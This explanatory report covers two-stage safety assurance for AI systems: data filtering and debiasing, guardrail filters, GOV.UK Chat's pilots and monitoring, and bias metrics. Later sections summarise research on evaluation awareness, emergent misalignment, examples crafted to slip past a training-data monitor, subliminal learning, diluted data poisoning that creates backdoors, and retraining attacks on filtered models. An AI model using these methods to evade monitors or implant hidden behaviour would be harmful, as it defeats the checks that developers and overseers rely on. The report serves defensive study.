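# Safety assurance for AI systems in two stages: data and guardrail checks before release, monitoring in use

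## What are the two stages, and why use both?

Safety assurance for an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of the measures that make the system safe and the evidence that justifies confidence in them. Developers generally carry it out in two stages. Before release, they select or correct the data, build filters to block harmful requests and answers, and test the result. After release, they or the organisation running the system watch how it behaves with real people and step in when something goes wrong. Both stages apply to decision models, such as those that select benefit claims for investigation, and to language models, which reply to whatever the public types.

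GOV.UK Chat is a language-model system that answers the British public's questions about government services. It officially launched in the government's mobile app on 14 May 2026. The launch announcement, the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), lists benefits among the three subjects most in demand. When somebody asks about childcare support, for example, the software searches government guidance for passages close in meaning to the question. A large language model made by Anthropic then writes an answer from those passages and links to the pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot does not decide anyone's claim, but people may act on what they read, and an answer that wrongly rules out a benefit could cost a household money.

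### What happens in each stage

The design stage covers everything developers decide, build and test before they release a system. For GOV.UK Chat, this included choosing the source material. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the record Britain's science and technology department published for the October 2025 pilot, staff start from more than 700,000 pages and exclude whole types of document likely to contain personal data. That leaves roughly 100,000 pages for the chatbot to search. Strictly speaking, data filtering means removing unwanted material from training data before a model learns from it, which the GOV.UK Chat team doesn't do because it trains no model of its own. A related measure, data debiasing, changes the training data, or the weight given to its records, to reduce unequal treatment of groups. It matters most for decision models that learn from past cases.

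The team then tested the chatbot by writing questions paired with ideal answers, using a language model to grade the chatbot's replies, and asking subject experts to read conversations. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute, a government body, also helped with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Two months before the launch, the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

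The deployment stage begins when a system enters "at least partial working operation", which is how *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the start of post-deployment. By this definition, GOV.UK Chat was already in the deployment stage during its two public pilots, one with 10,136 users of a web version and one with 641 users of the app, months before its general release. A product can therefore go through both stages several times, with staff using what they learn from a pilot of one version to design the next. In the web pilot, some users phrased questions so ambiguously that they got no answer, so the developers enabled the chatbot to ask clarifying questions.

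The main activity in the deployment stage is monitoring, which means measuring a system in real use so that people or software can respond to the results. NIST's definition is broader and includes any type of measurement, but measurements protect people only if they lead to a response. GOV.UK Chat's automated live monitoring tracks performance continuously and flags possible safety and quality problems for human review. The system also stores questions and answers for 12 months so that staff can review them later.

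### Guardrail filters and monitoring

A guardrail filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. It is distinct from monitoring, although both operate while the public is using the system. GOV.UK Chat checks both the questions sent to its language model and the answers the model drafts. Before the model writes anything, the software rejects any question containing patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers or card numbers, and another layer blocks inappropriate queries. Once the model has drafted an answer, a further language-model check looks for unwanted advice and assesses the draft's tone and quality. The user receives the draft only if it passes.

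The two stages differ in when people make the decisions. In the design stage, developers choose what a guardrail filter should catch, tune how readily it blocks, and test it. After release, the filter applies those settings to each message immediately. Monitoring covers many conversations, often afterwards, and produces alerts or trends that require a response, which may well be to retune the filter. The same classifier can serve as a guardrail when its verdict stops an answer and as part of monitoring when its verdict puts the conversation in a reviewer's queue.

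GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to reply, and the team would like to show users each answer as the model writes it. But a filter designed to check whole answers can't approve a partial one, so the Government Digital Service expects to have to redesign some of its guardrails first.

Guardrails also differ in how far anyone can vouch for them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is written from the viewpoint of engineers of critical systems, such as aircraft controls, and describes two ways to justify confidence in an AI system. Developers can try to make the AI component itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and examination, or they can assume it will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler guards that engineers thoroughly understand. GOV.UK Chat uses both approaches. A programmer can read its email-address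 check line by line. The check on finished answers is itself a language model, which nobody can verify that way, so confidence in it has to come mostly from testing.

### Counting the errors

A filter or monitor either flags a case or leaves it alone, and can be wrong both ways. Suppose that developers test a guardrail filter on 1,000 messages to a benefits chatbot. Experts have judged 100 of the messages harmful (attempts, perhaps, to get help with a false claim) and the other 900 harmless. The counts might come out like this:

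| | Filter flags the message | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless message | 18 false positives | 882 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the filter catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 18 of 900, or 2%.
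- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful: 90 of 108, or about 83%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

The same table applies to a decision model that selects benefit claims for investigation. Here, a false positive is a correct claim that officials investigate, and a false negative is an incorrect claim that nobody checks.

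Recall and the false positive rate each describe one row of the table. Precision mixes the rows, so it depends on prevalence as well:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of harmful material than real traffic does. If only 1% of live messages are harmful, the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, will catch 9 of the 10 harmful messages in every thousand and block about 20 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 83% to about 31%.

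The Government Digital Service reported that GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 known attempts by users to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, during its two pilots. This is the chatbot's best-known safety figure, a recall of 100% on the attempts that staff know about. It would not include an attempt that both the guardrails and the staff missed, and it doesn't measure how many honest questions the guardrails turned away.

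A clean record over 508 attempts also doesn't establish that failure is very rare. As a rule of thumb, no failures in *n* independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 0.6%. Attackers who learn from each other make that bound optimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby offer one failure in a million demands as an example of what "rarely" might mean in an assurance claim, and argue that testing alone cannot supply that level of confidence. DSIT records that the outside specialists who tested GOV.UK Chat found it resilient overall but pointed out that nobody can guarantee that every jailbreak will fail.

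### Distribution shift and predictive validity

The fall in precision above is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Besides prevalence, the mix of subjects, the people asking or the correct answers may change. Changes in the correct answers are a particular problem for benefits, where rates and rules change often. Staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes chatbots that presented outdated information as current after a policy or figure had changed. A model that passed a test in the spring could fail the same question in the autumn because the government had changed the payment.

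Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts the real outcome it stands for. The term comes from educational and psychological testing, where an entrance exam has predictive validity if candidates with high marks go on to do well in the course. For AI systems, the general verdict so far is discouraging. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", and Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes its conclusion that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

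By contrast, GOV.UK Chat offers a little evidence that pilot results can hold up in wider use. The team opened it to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, partly to observe it in real conditions. In the following weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot. But the pilot users also used the GOV.UK app, so the two groups probably differed only slightly, and the announcement gives no figures for the comparison.

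### Why measure again after release?

Rao and colleagues draw on three workshops and a review of 87 papers to argue for measuring AI systems after deployment. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens when real people use a system. There is also some evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

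A language model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence about the next thousand, and an average over single attempts can hide a good deal of inconsistency. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When a family counted as correct only if every repeat of every variant was right, the average fell to 85.8%. A text chatbot may well be more consistent than this, because most of the wrong answers involved reading images and the researchers had built the families around questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

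The remaining reason is that a new context brings effects nobody planned for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that this is so hard to avoid because hazards lie in the environment, so it makes no sense to discuss the safety of software apart from where and how people use it. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. A language model intended for thousands of uses has no single environment for developers to analyse in advance.

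The design stage is still necessary because monitoring finds faults after users have met them. That is tolerable when the fault is a clumsy answer, but much less so when it stops a payment. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing where some failures are acceptable, but rule it out as the main strategy where the harm would be irreversible.

The two-stage division is older than language models. Software engineers had long talked about "shifting left", or moving quality checks earlier in development. By 2008 many were adopting DevOps, a set of practices that combines developing software with running it and uses automated testing throughout. Machine-learning teams later added MLOps, which includes automated monitoring of deployed models. Rao and colleagues caution that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

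### From a score to harm

A safety score before release matters because of what it implies about the system's behaviour in use and, through that, about harm to people. Either inference can fail while the other holds. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation concerned with how tax affects people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy than the official 90%, though from a much smaller sample and on tax alone. Both figures could be correct, because accuracy on tax questions can differ from the average over all topics.

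One question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their heating payment. The chatbot answered, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner who also has rental income or savings interest might owe the money. Further down, the answer suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. An assessor could reasonably mark it as partly correct, but would not know whether it does any harm, because that depends on the pensioner's other income and whether they read past the first line.

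This last link is also hard to check with user surveys. In the app pilot's survey, 73% of the 45 respondents found the chatbot useful, but a pensioner who had just been wrongly told that they owe nothing would have good reason to say the same.

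## What can changing the training data achieve?

A model learns its patterns from training data, so changing that data is the earliest way developers can correct the model. Debiasing, which adjusts the records or how much each one counts, is mainly used for decision models. Filtering matters most for language models, because they learn from collections of text too large for anyone to read.

With either method, developers can check exactly how they changed the data, but they can be much less sure what a model will learn from it.

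### Reweighting, step by step

Suppose a city wants to train a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate, using records of 1,000 past investigations. A record is positive if investigators found an error and negative if they did not. Group A has 600 records, of which 180 (30%) are positive, and group B has 400, of which 200 (50%) are positive. An ordinary model trained on these records will tend to rate claims from group B as riskier.

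Reweighting, which Amsterdam applied to a model of this kind, breaks the link between group and outcome without altering any record. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out the standard version, which they call "reweighing". Every record receives a weight that depends only on its group, *a*, and its outcome, *y*:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) ÷ P(a, y)

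Here P(a) is the share of records that belong to the group, P(y) is the share that have the outcome, and P(a, y) is the share that have both. If group and outcome were unrelated, the share with both would be P(a) × P(y). The weight is this expected share divided by the actual share, P(a, y).

Take the positive records from group A. The group makes up 0.6 of the data and positives make up 0.38 (380 of 1,000), so the expected share is 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.228, or 228 records. There are only 180, so each gets a weight of 228 ÷ 180, or about 1.27. The same calculation gives the other three weights:

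| Records | Actual number | Number expected if group and outcome were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 180 | 228 | 1.27 |
| Group A, negative | 420 | 372 | 0.89 |
| Group B, positive | 200 | 152 | 0.76 |
| Group B, negative | 200 | 248 | 1.24 |

After weighting, group A counts as 228 positives out of 600 and group B as 152 out of 400. Both groups are 38% positive, the same rate as the whole dataset.

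During training, the software multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the weight of the record. The penalty for missing a positive from group A therefore rises from 1 to 1.27, and the penalty for missing one from group B falls from 1 to 0.76. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that one yes-or-no characteristic and one yes-or-no outcome produce only four different weights. Each further characteristic doubles the number, so a city that also wanted to balance its data by sex would need eight weights, some of them calculated from much smaller groups.

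### From balanced data to balanced decisions

Reweighting makes group and outcome statistically independent in the weighted records, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will flag the two groups equally often. Kamiran and Calders argued only that a classifier trained on such data was "likely" to discriminate less.

For example, if a model classified every training record correctly, the weights would have no penalties to multiply, and the model would flag 30% of group A and 50% of group B with or without them. Real models make many mistakes, mostly on borderline cases, and those are the cases that reweighting affects.

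In logistic regression, a simple and common model that turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability, reweighting multiplies the odds of a positive within each group by the ratio of the group's two weights. That ratio is about 1.43 for group A and 0.61 for group B. Suppose the unweighted model gives a claim from group B a 60% chance of containing an error, which is odds of 1.5. Reweighting cuts the odds to 0.92, or a 48% chance. If the city investigates everything above 50%, it will no longer investigate this claim. A claim from group A at 45% rises to 54%, so the city will now investigate it. A claim from group B at 95% falls only to 92%, and the city will investigate it either way.

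*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula, which holds for large samples and a correctly specified logistic regression that includes the group as an input. The formula also shows that the correction shifts the smaller group more, because the weights pull both groups towards the overall rate, which the larger group largely determines. In the city's records, group B is the smaller one and its odds shift by more.

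Ionescu and colleagues then measured how much reweighting worsens predictions. They generated 10,000 artificial records at a time, trained six types of model on them with and without reweighting, and repeated this 3,000 times. Because they generated the outcomes themselves, they knew every label was correct. In one setting, a minority making up 20% of the records had a prevalence of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. With logistic regression, reweighting reduced the gap in how often the model flagged the two groups from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. It also lowered recall in the minority from 69.3% to 63.2%, which means about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group.

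Reweighting shrank the difference in recall between the groups from 10.3 points to 2.1, but roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from recall getting worse in the minority. Overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a point, so a developer looking at the usual summary scores could easily have taken this for a success. With one type of model, a decision tree, the two groups had almost equal recall before reweighting, which opened a gap of 4.3 points.

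Whether a missed case hurts anybody depends on what a flag leads to. Ionescu and colleagues were considering medicine, where a missed case of postpartum depression can leave a mother without treatment. In benefit investigations, being flagged is itself the burden, so another of their results matters more. When the minority had the lower prevalence, 7% against 10%, reweighting raised the share of its members that the model flagged from 4.7% to 6.4%. If each flag meant an investigation, the lower-prevalence group would face about a third more investigations than before, in order to bring its rate closer to the other group's.

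This might still be justified if the original records were wrong. Group B's 50% could reflect a real difference. It could also be selection bias, if officials mostly opened group B's files when they already had strong evidence but chose group A's roughly at random. Or it could be label bias, if they recorded an ambiguous form as an error when it came from group B but let it pass when it came from group A. *How to be fair?* (2024) tested reweighting against both problems by adding each kind of bias to a dataset at increasing strength and comparing the results with those of a model trained on the unbiased original. Reweighting dealt with selection bias but not label bias, because it changes how much each record counts and leaves wrong labels in place.

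Ionescu and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about one form of label bias, though they did not simulate it. If a group's cases go unrecorded because doctors screen its members less often, reweighting will raise the group's predicted risk and may make up part of the shortfall. No one can tell from the city's table alone which explanation is true, because all of them produce the same 200 positives out of 400. The city would have to find out how its officials chose and judged the files.

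### Other ways to debias data

For training software that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling. The developer draws records from each of the four categories until that category reaches its expected size. For the city, this would mean drawing 228 positives from group A's 180, so that some appear twice, and keeping only 152 of group B's 200. The simplest version chooses records at random. Another version, preferential sampling, duplicates and drops borderline records first, on the theory that discrimination most often changes the outcome in close cases. Both versions give the same guarantee as reweighting and leave the same gap between the data and the model. Resampling also discards some real records and repeats others.

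A more intrusive method, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes the labels. The city would relabel 48 of group A's negatives as positive and 48 of group B's positives as negative, again choosing borderline cases. Both groups would then be 38% positive. In their experiments, massaging and preferential sampling were especially good at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. But if the original labels were correct, the city would be training its model on 96 incorrect labels.

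Developers can also add swapped-identity examples. They copy each record and change only the stated identity, for example from man to woman, or from "he" to "she" in text, while keeping the outcome. If the city did this, it would have 1,000 records for each group, with 380 positives in each. The guarantee is stronger than for reweighting in one respect, because the stated identity no longer predicts the outcome even among people who are alike in every other way. But the other details in the record can still reveal the group. If most people in group B live in a few districts, their copied records keep those addresses, and the model can still learn that claims from those districts are risky. When the model is in use, most claimants from those districts will be in group B.

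An address of this kind is a proxy variable, a characteristic that stands in for group membership because it correlates with it. Kamiran and Calders found that deleting the group column from the training data does not always remove the discrimination. They call this the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Deleting the most closely related columns as well may not be enough, because several weak proxies may add up to a strong one, and each further deletion also removes information about the claim itself.

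Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared modern forms of these methods on real data in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. One task was to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. With an uncorrected model, the rates of predicted high earnings for men and women differed by 18.1 percentage points. MirrorFair trains one model on the original records and another on records with the sex swapped, then combines their predictions. It reduced the gap to 13.0 points. LTDD, which removes the parts of each characteristic that correlate with sex, reduced it to 13.3. Neither method lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

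But LTDD widened a different gap. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the difference between men and women in how often the model recognised this grew from 9.6 to 12.0 percentage points. The equivalent gap by race also grew when the researchers used LTDD to reduce racial differences. On another dataset, about reoffending, LTDD greatly narrowed both gaps. A developer therefore can't tell from a method's name or its results elsewhere which inequalities it will reduce, and has to measure the trained model's performance for each group on data that hasn't been rebalanced.

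### How filtering works

A data filter is a classifier, much like a guardrail filter, but it runs on documents before the model is trained. It scores each document by how likely it is to contain unwanted material, and the developers delete every document that scores above a cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more of the unwanted material but also more harmless text. Developers can choose a cut-off by training models on data filtered at several cut-offs and comparing what the models have learned. Cost limits the choice of classifier, because it has to score hundreds of millions of documents.

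Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how Anthropic tried to keep models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried six classification methods, ranging from a search for the names of dangerous things to a prompt asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the company's larger models, to judge each document. They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Running it over all the pretraining data would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller model that they had trained for the purpose, which scored 0.94.

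The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, topping up the filtered set so that both had the same number of documents. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous science, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points. The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that there wasn't much to remove. Performance on general knowledge, prose and computer code did not drop significantly. When the researchers filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

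One of the filters failed even though it used the classifier with the highest test score. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.96, to the small one as a second step. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect distribution shift, since real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. They could only discover the failure by training a model.

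### What filtering prevented in the Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers can't monitor how people use these models or recall the copies, and users can remove any guardrail filter supplied with them. Almost all of the safety assurance therefore has to happen in the design stage.

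The filter had two steps. The first checked each document against a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the documents in the main training collection contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second step, a small classifier trained on 198,184 examples identified which of the remaining documents were really about the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

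The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. Their strong filter skipped the second step and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. When they used the classifier to review that smaller set, they removed only 4.96% of it, because the classifier labelled nearly half of what the word list had caught there as harmless.

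With this data they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They tested the models with public questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this second version the filtered models did no better than chance, and on unrelated subjects they performed as well as the unfiltered model.

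More importantly, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after the researchers attacked them with 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, the strongest of the rival methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. The same retraining made no difference to the filtered models, since they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

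O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this would stop a determined attacker, who could run the training for longer at little extra cost. They think assembling good training material would be harder, and note that the fairly harmless dataset behind their test, along with its questions, cost more than $200,000 to create. Their models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, let alone late 2026. These experiments couldn't show whether a far more capable model could work out the missing knowledge from the rest of science.

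### What filtering does not stop

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data answered well when they could read the abstract. This is a serious limitation because many products now supply the model with information. GOV.UK Chat, for example, writes its answers from passages that its software looks up. If a product can search the web, its model can still find information that was filtered out of the training data.

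Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. But when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed. They also tried teaching models deliberately false biology rather than just leaving them ignorant, but this brought no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

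The same limitation could be useful for a model that the developer hosts and controls. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The developer would then control access to the material at deployment instead of through the training data, and could change who has access later.

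Filtering also seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. In 2025, two other teams, led by Pratyush Maini and Kenneth Li, removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked Maini's models and found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining. They speculate that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because these appear in few documents. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a harmful request, requires no exact information, so a model can learn it from almost any text. A model may also need examples of abuse in its training data to recognise and refuse it. If this is right, filtering suits a short list of dangerous subjects, and developers will need other methods to control how a model treats people.

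### Who loses when text disappears

The harmless material that a filter deletes by mistake is whatever most resembles its target. OpenAI reported an early example in 2022, after it had filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training images for DALL-E 2, its image generator. Women then appeared less often in the pictures that the model produced. A filter for sexual images will have this effect if it flags pictures of women more readily than pictures of men. To counter this, OpenAI reweighted the remaining images, giving more influence to the kinds that the filter had thinned out.

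Language models had shown a similar problem a year earlier. In 2021, teams led by Johannes Welbl and Albert Xu separately found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling text about minority groups and text in the dialects that some of those groups use. Classifiers had learned to associate the names of minority groups with abuse because abusive messages often mention them.

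Later research has made filters more precise but has done less to settle this question. O'Brien and colleagues still list cultural bias among the known difficulties of filtering web text. They found no loss on unrelated subjects, but they used standard tests of school and university knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. None of these compares how well a model understands different dialects, so a loss of the kind that Welbl and Xu found could have gone unnoticed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't cover. Filters aimed at weapons science will probably do less of this damage than filters aimed at offensive language, because the harmless text closest to their target is ordinary biology and chemistry, which students and nurses are more likely to need.

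One way to lose less useful knowledge is to delete smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers at Anthropic and Stanford removed individual tokens, whereas earlier filters had removed whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering gave a better trade-off between removing that knowledge and keeping the rest. Anthropic has also published a method that doesn't delete data during training but confines dangerous knowledge to one part of a model's parameters, which developers can then remove.

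### Harmful data that looks harmless

All these filters rely on harmful training data being recognisable when read, but several studies have found exceptions. The most worrying involve emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of examples makes a model behave badly on different subjects. Early cases used openly bad examples, such as incorrect advice, which a filter could in principle find. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which proposes a standard way to measure the effect, lists several studies that produced it with harmless or unrelated data. It also warns that the reported rates depend heavily on the model, the data and the training set-up, so a rate from one experiment is a poor guide to the rate in another.

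In October 2026, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues reported a test of training-data screening in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude to write examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned without triggering a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor, while a real attacker would usually have to guess how the screening works. Anthropic also has other defences. The researchers suggest using the resulting examples, which pass the monitor but teach misaligned behaviour, to improve future monitors.

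In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to have a particular trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model sometimes became obsessed with cats too, even though neither a person nor a model reading the data would have found anything about cats in it.

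Later work suggests that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in small open-weight models only when they used LoRA, a method of further training that saves computation by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In one experiment, training raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50% when the instructions were the same as in training, but only to about 13% when the researchers left them out. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect consistently in larger OpenAI models, using the company's own retraining service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so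 Nief and colleagues could not examine those cases.

This sensitivity to context also makes such effects harder to test for. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on poisoned data that had little effect by itself. When they mixed in clean data of a similar form, the models acquired a backdoor, meaning they behaved badly only when a particular trigger was present. In one case, a model trained on the poisoned data alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than an untrained one. After training on a mixture that was 80% clean, it did so 16% of the time with the trigger, while its behaviour under ordinary instructions did not change.

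Adding clean data can strengthen the poison, contrary to what one would normally expect. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple model of learning. If every example contains the trigger, the data give the model no basis for linking the bad behaviour to the trigger in particular. Clean examples without the trigger provide the missing contrast. The same records can therefore be nearly harmless in one training set and harmful in another, so a developer who screens and approves two datasets separately has not checked what a model will learn from them together.

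## Do bias scores measured before release predict unfair treatment in use?

A developer who has debiased the training data still has to check whether the finished model treats people equally. Developers usually do this with a bias score, a number that summarises how differently a model handles two groups. Researchers have invented dozens of these scores, and some are much closer than others to measuring how a model's use affects people.

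An intrinsic score measures a model's internal representations or its responses to short test sentences, without a real task. For example, it might measure whether a model associates men's names with careers and women's names with families. An extrinsic score measures how well the model performs a task for different groups. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) gives the example of a system that filters CVs. If its recall is higher for men than for women, it overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. The harm to those women is clear, while the consequences of the association between names and careers are much less clear.

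Intrinsic scores are attractive because a developer can compute them before knowing what the model will be used for. But they are useful as a safety measure only if they predict extrinsic scores, and extrinsic scores in turn predict how the system treats people after release. Researchers have studied the first link far more than the second.

### How the word embedding association test works

The best-known intrinsic score is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test that measures how readily people pair concepts such as "female" and "family".

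A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers that defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

WEAT needs four lists of words. Two hold the targets, such as stereotypically male jobs (X) and stereotypically female jobs (Y). The other two hold the attributes, such as male pronouns (A) and female pronouns (B). Each target word, *w*, gets an association score:

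s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to A − average cosine similarity of w to B

The effect size then compares the two lists of targets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words

Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| Job | Average similarity to "he" and "him" | Average similarity to "she" and "her" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic (X) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
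| Physician (X) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Secretary (Y) | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Nurse (Y) | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

The average is 0.15 for the male jobs and −0.10 for the female ones, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.155, so the effect size is about 1.6. An effect size of zero would mean the two lists of jobs were equally close to the male pronouns, relative to the female ones.

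A WEAT score depends heavily on the word lists used. In Spanish, for example, words that share a grammatical gender end up closer together whatever they mean, and *ciencia* (science) and *escultura* (sculpture) are both feminine. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that a literal Spanish translation of WEAT gave misleading results for this reason, so they rewrote the lists.

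Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to show that embeddings absorb human-like associations from text. Other researchers then used it to judge whether a debiasing method had worked. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for whole sentences, but knew of no research confirming that a lower score makes an application fairer.

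### Do associations predict performance on a task?

To test this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models. They started with two common types of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and made more and less biased versions of each to get a wide range of bias scores. They either removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that supported or contradicted a stereotype, or changed the word vectors directly. They then built task models on the altered embeddings and compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the task models' gaps in precision and recall between groups.

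One task was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps on this task for word2vec but none for fastText, which builds words out of smaller fragments. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where the results were worse. In English, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers had moved the arrows and negative when they had changed the training text. They found no relationship that held across tasks and languages, and advised developers to measure bias in the application itself.

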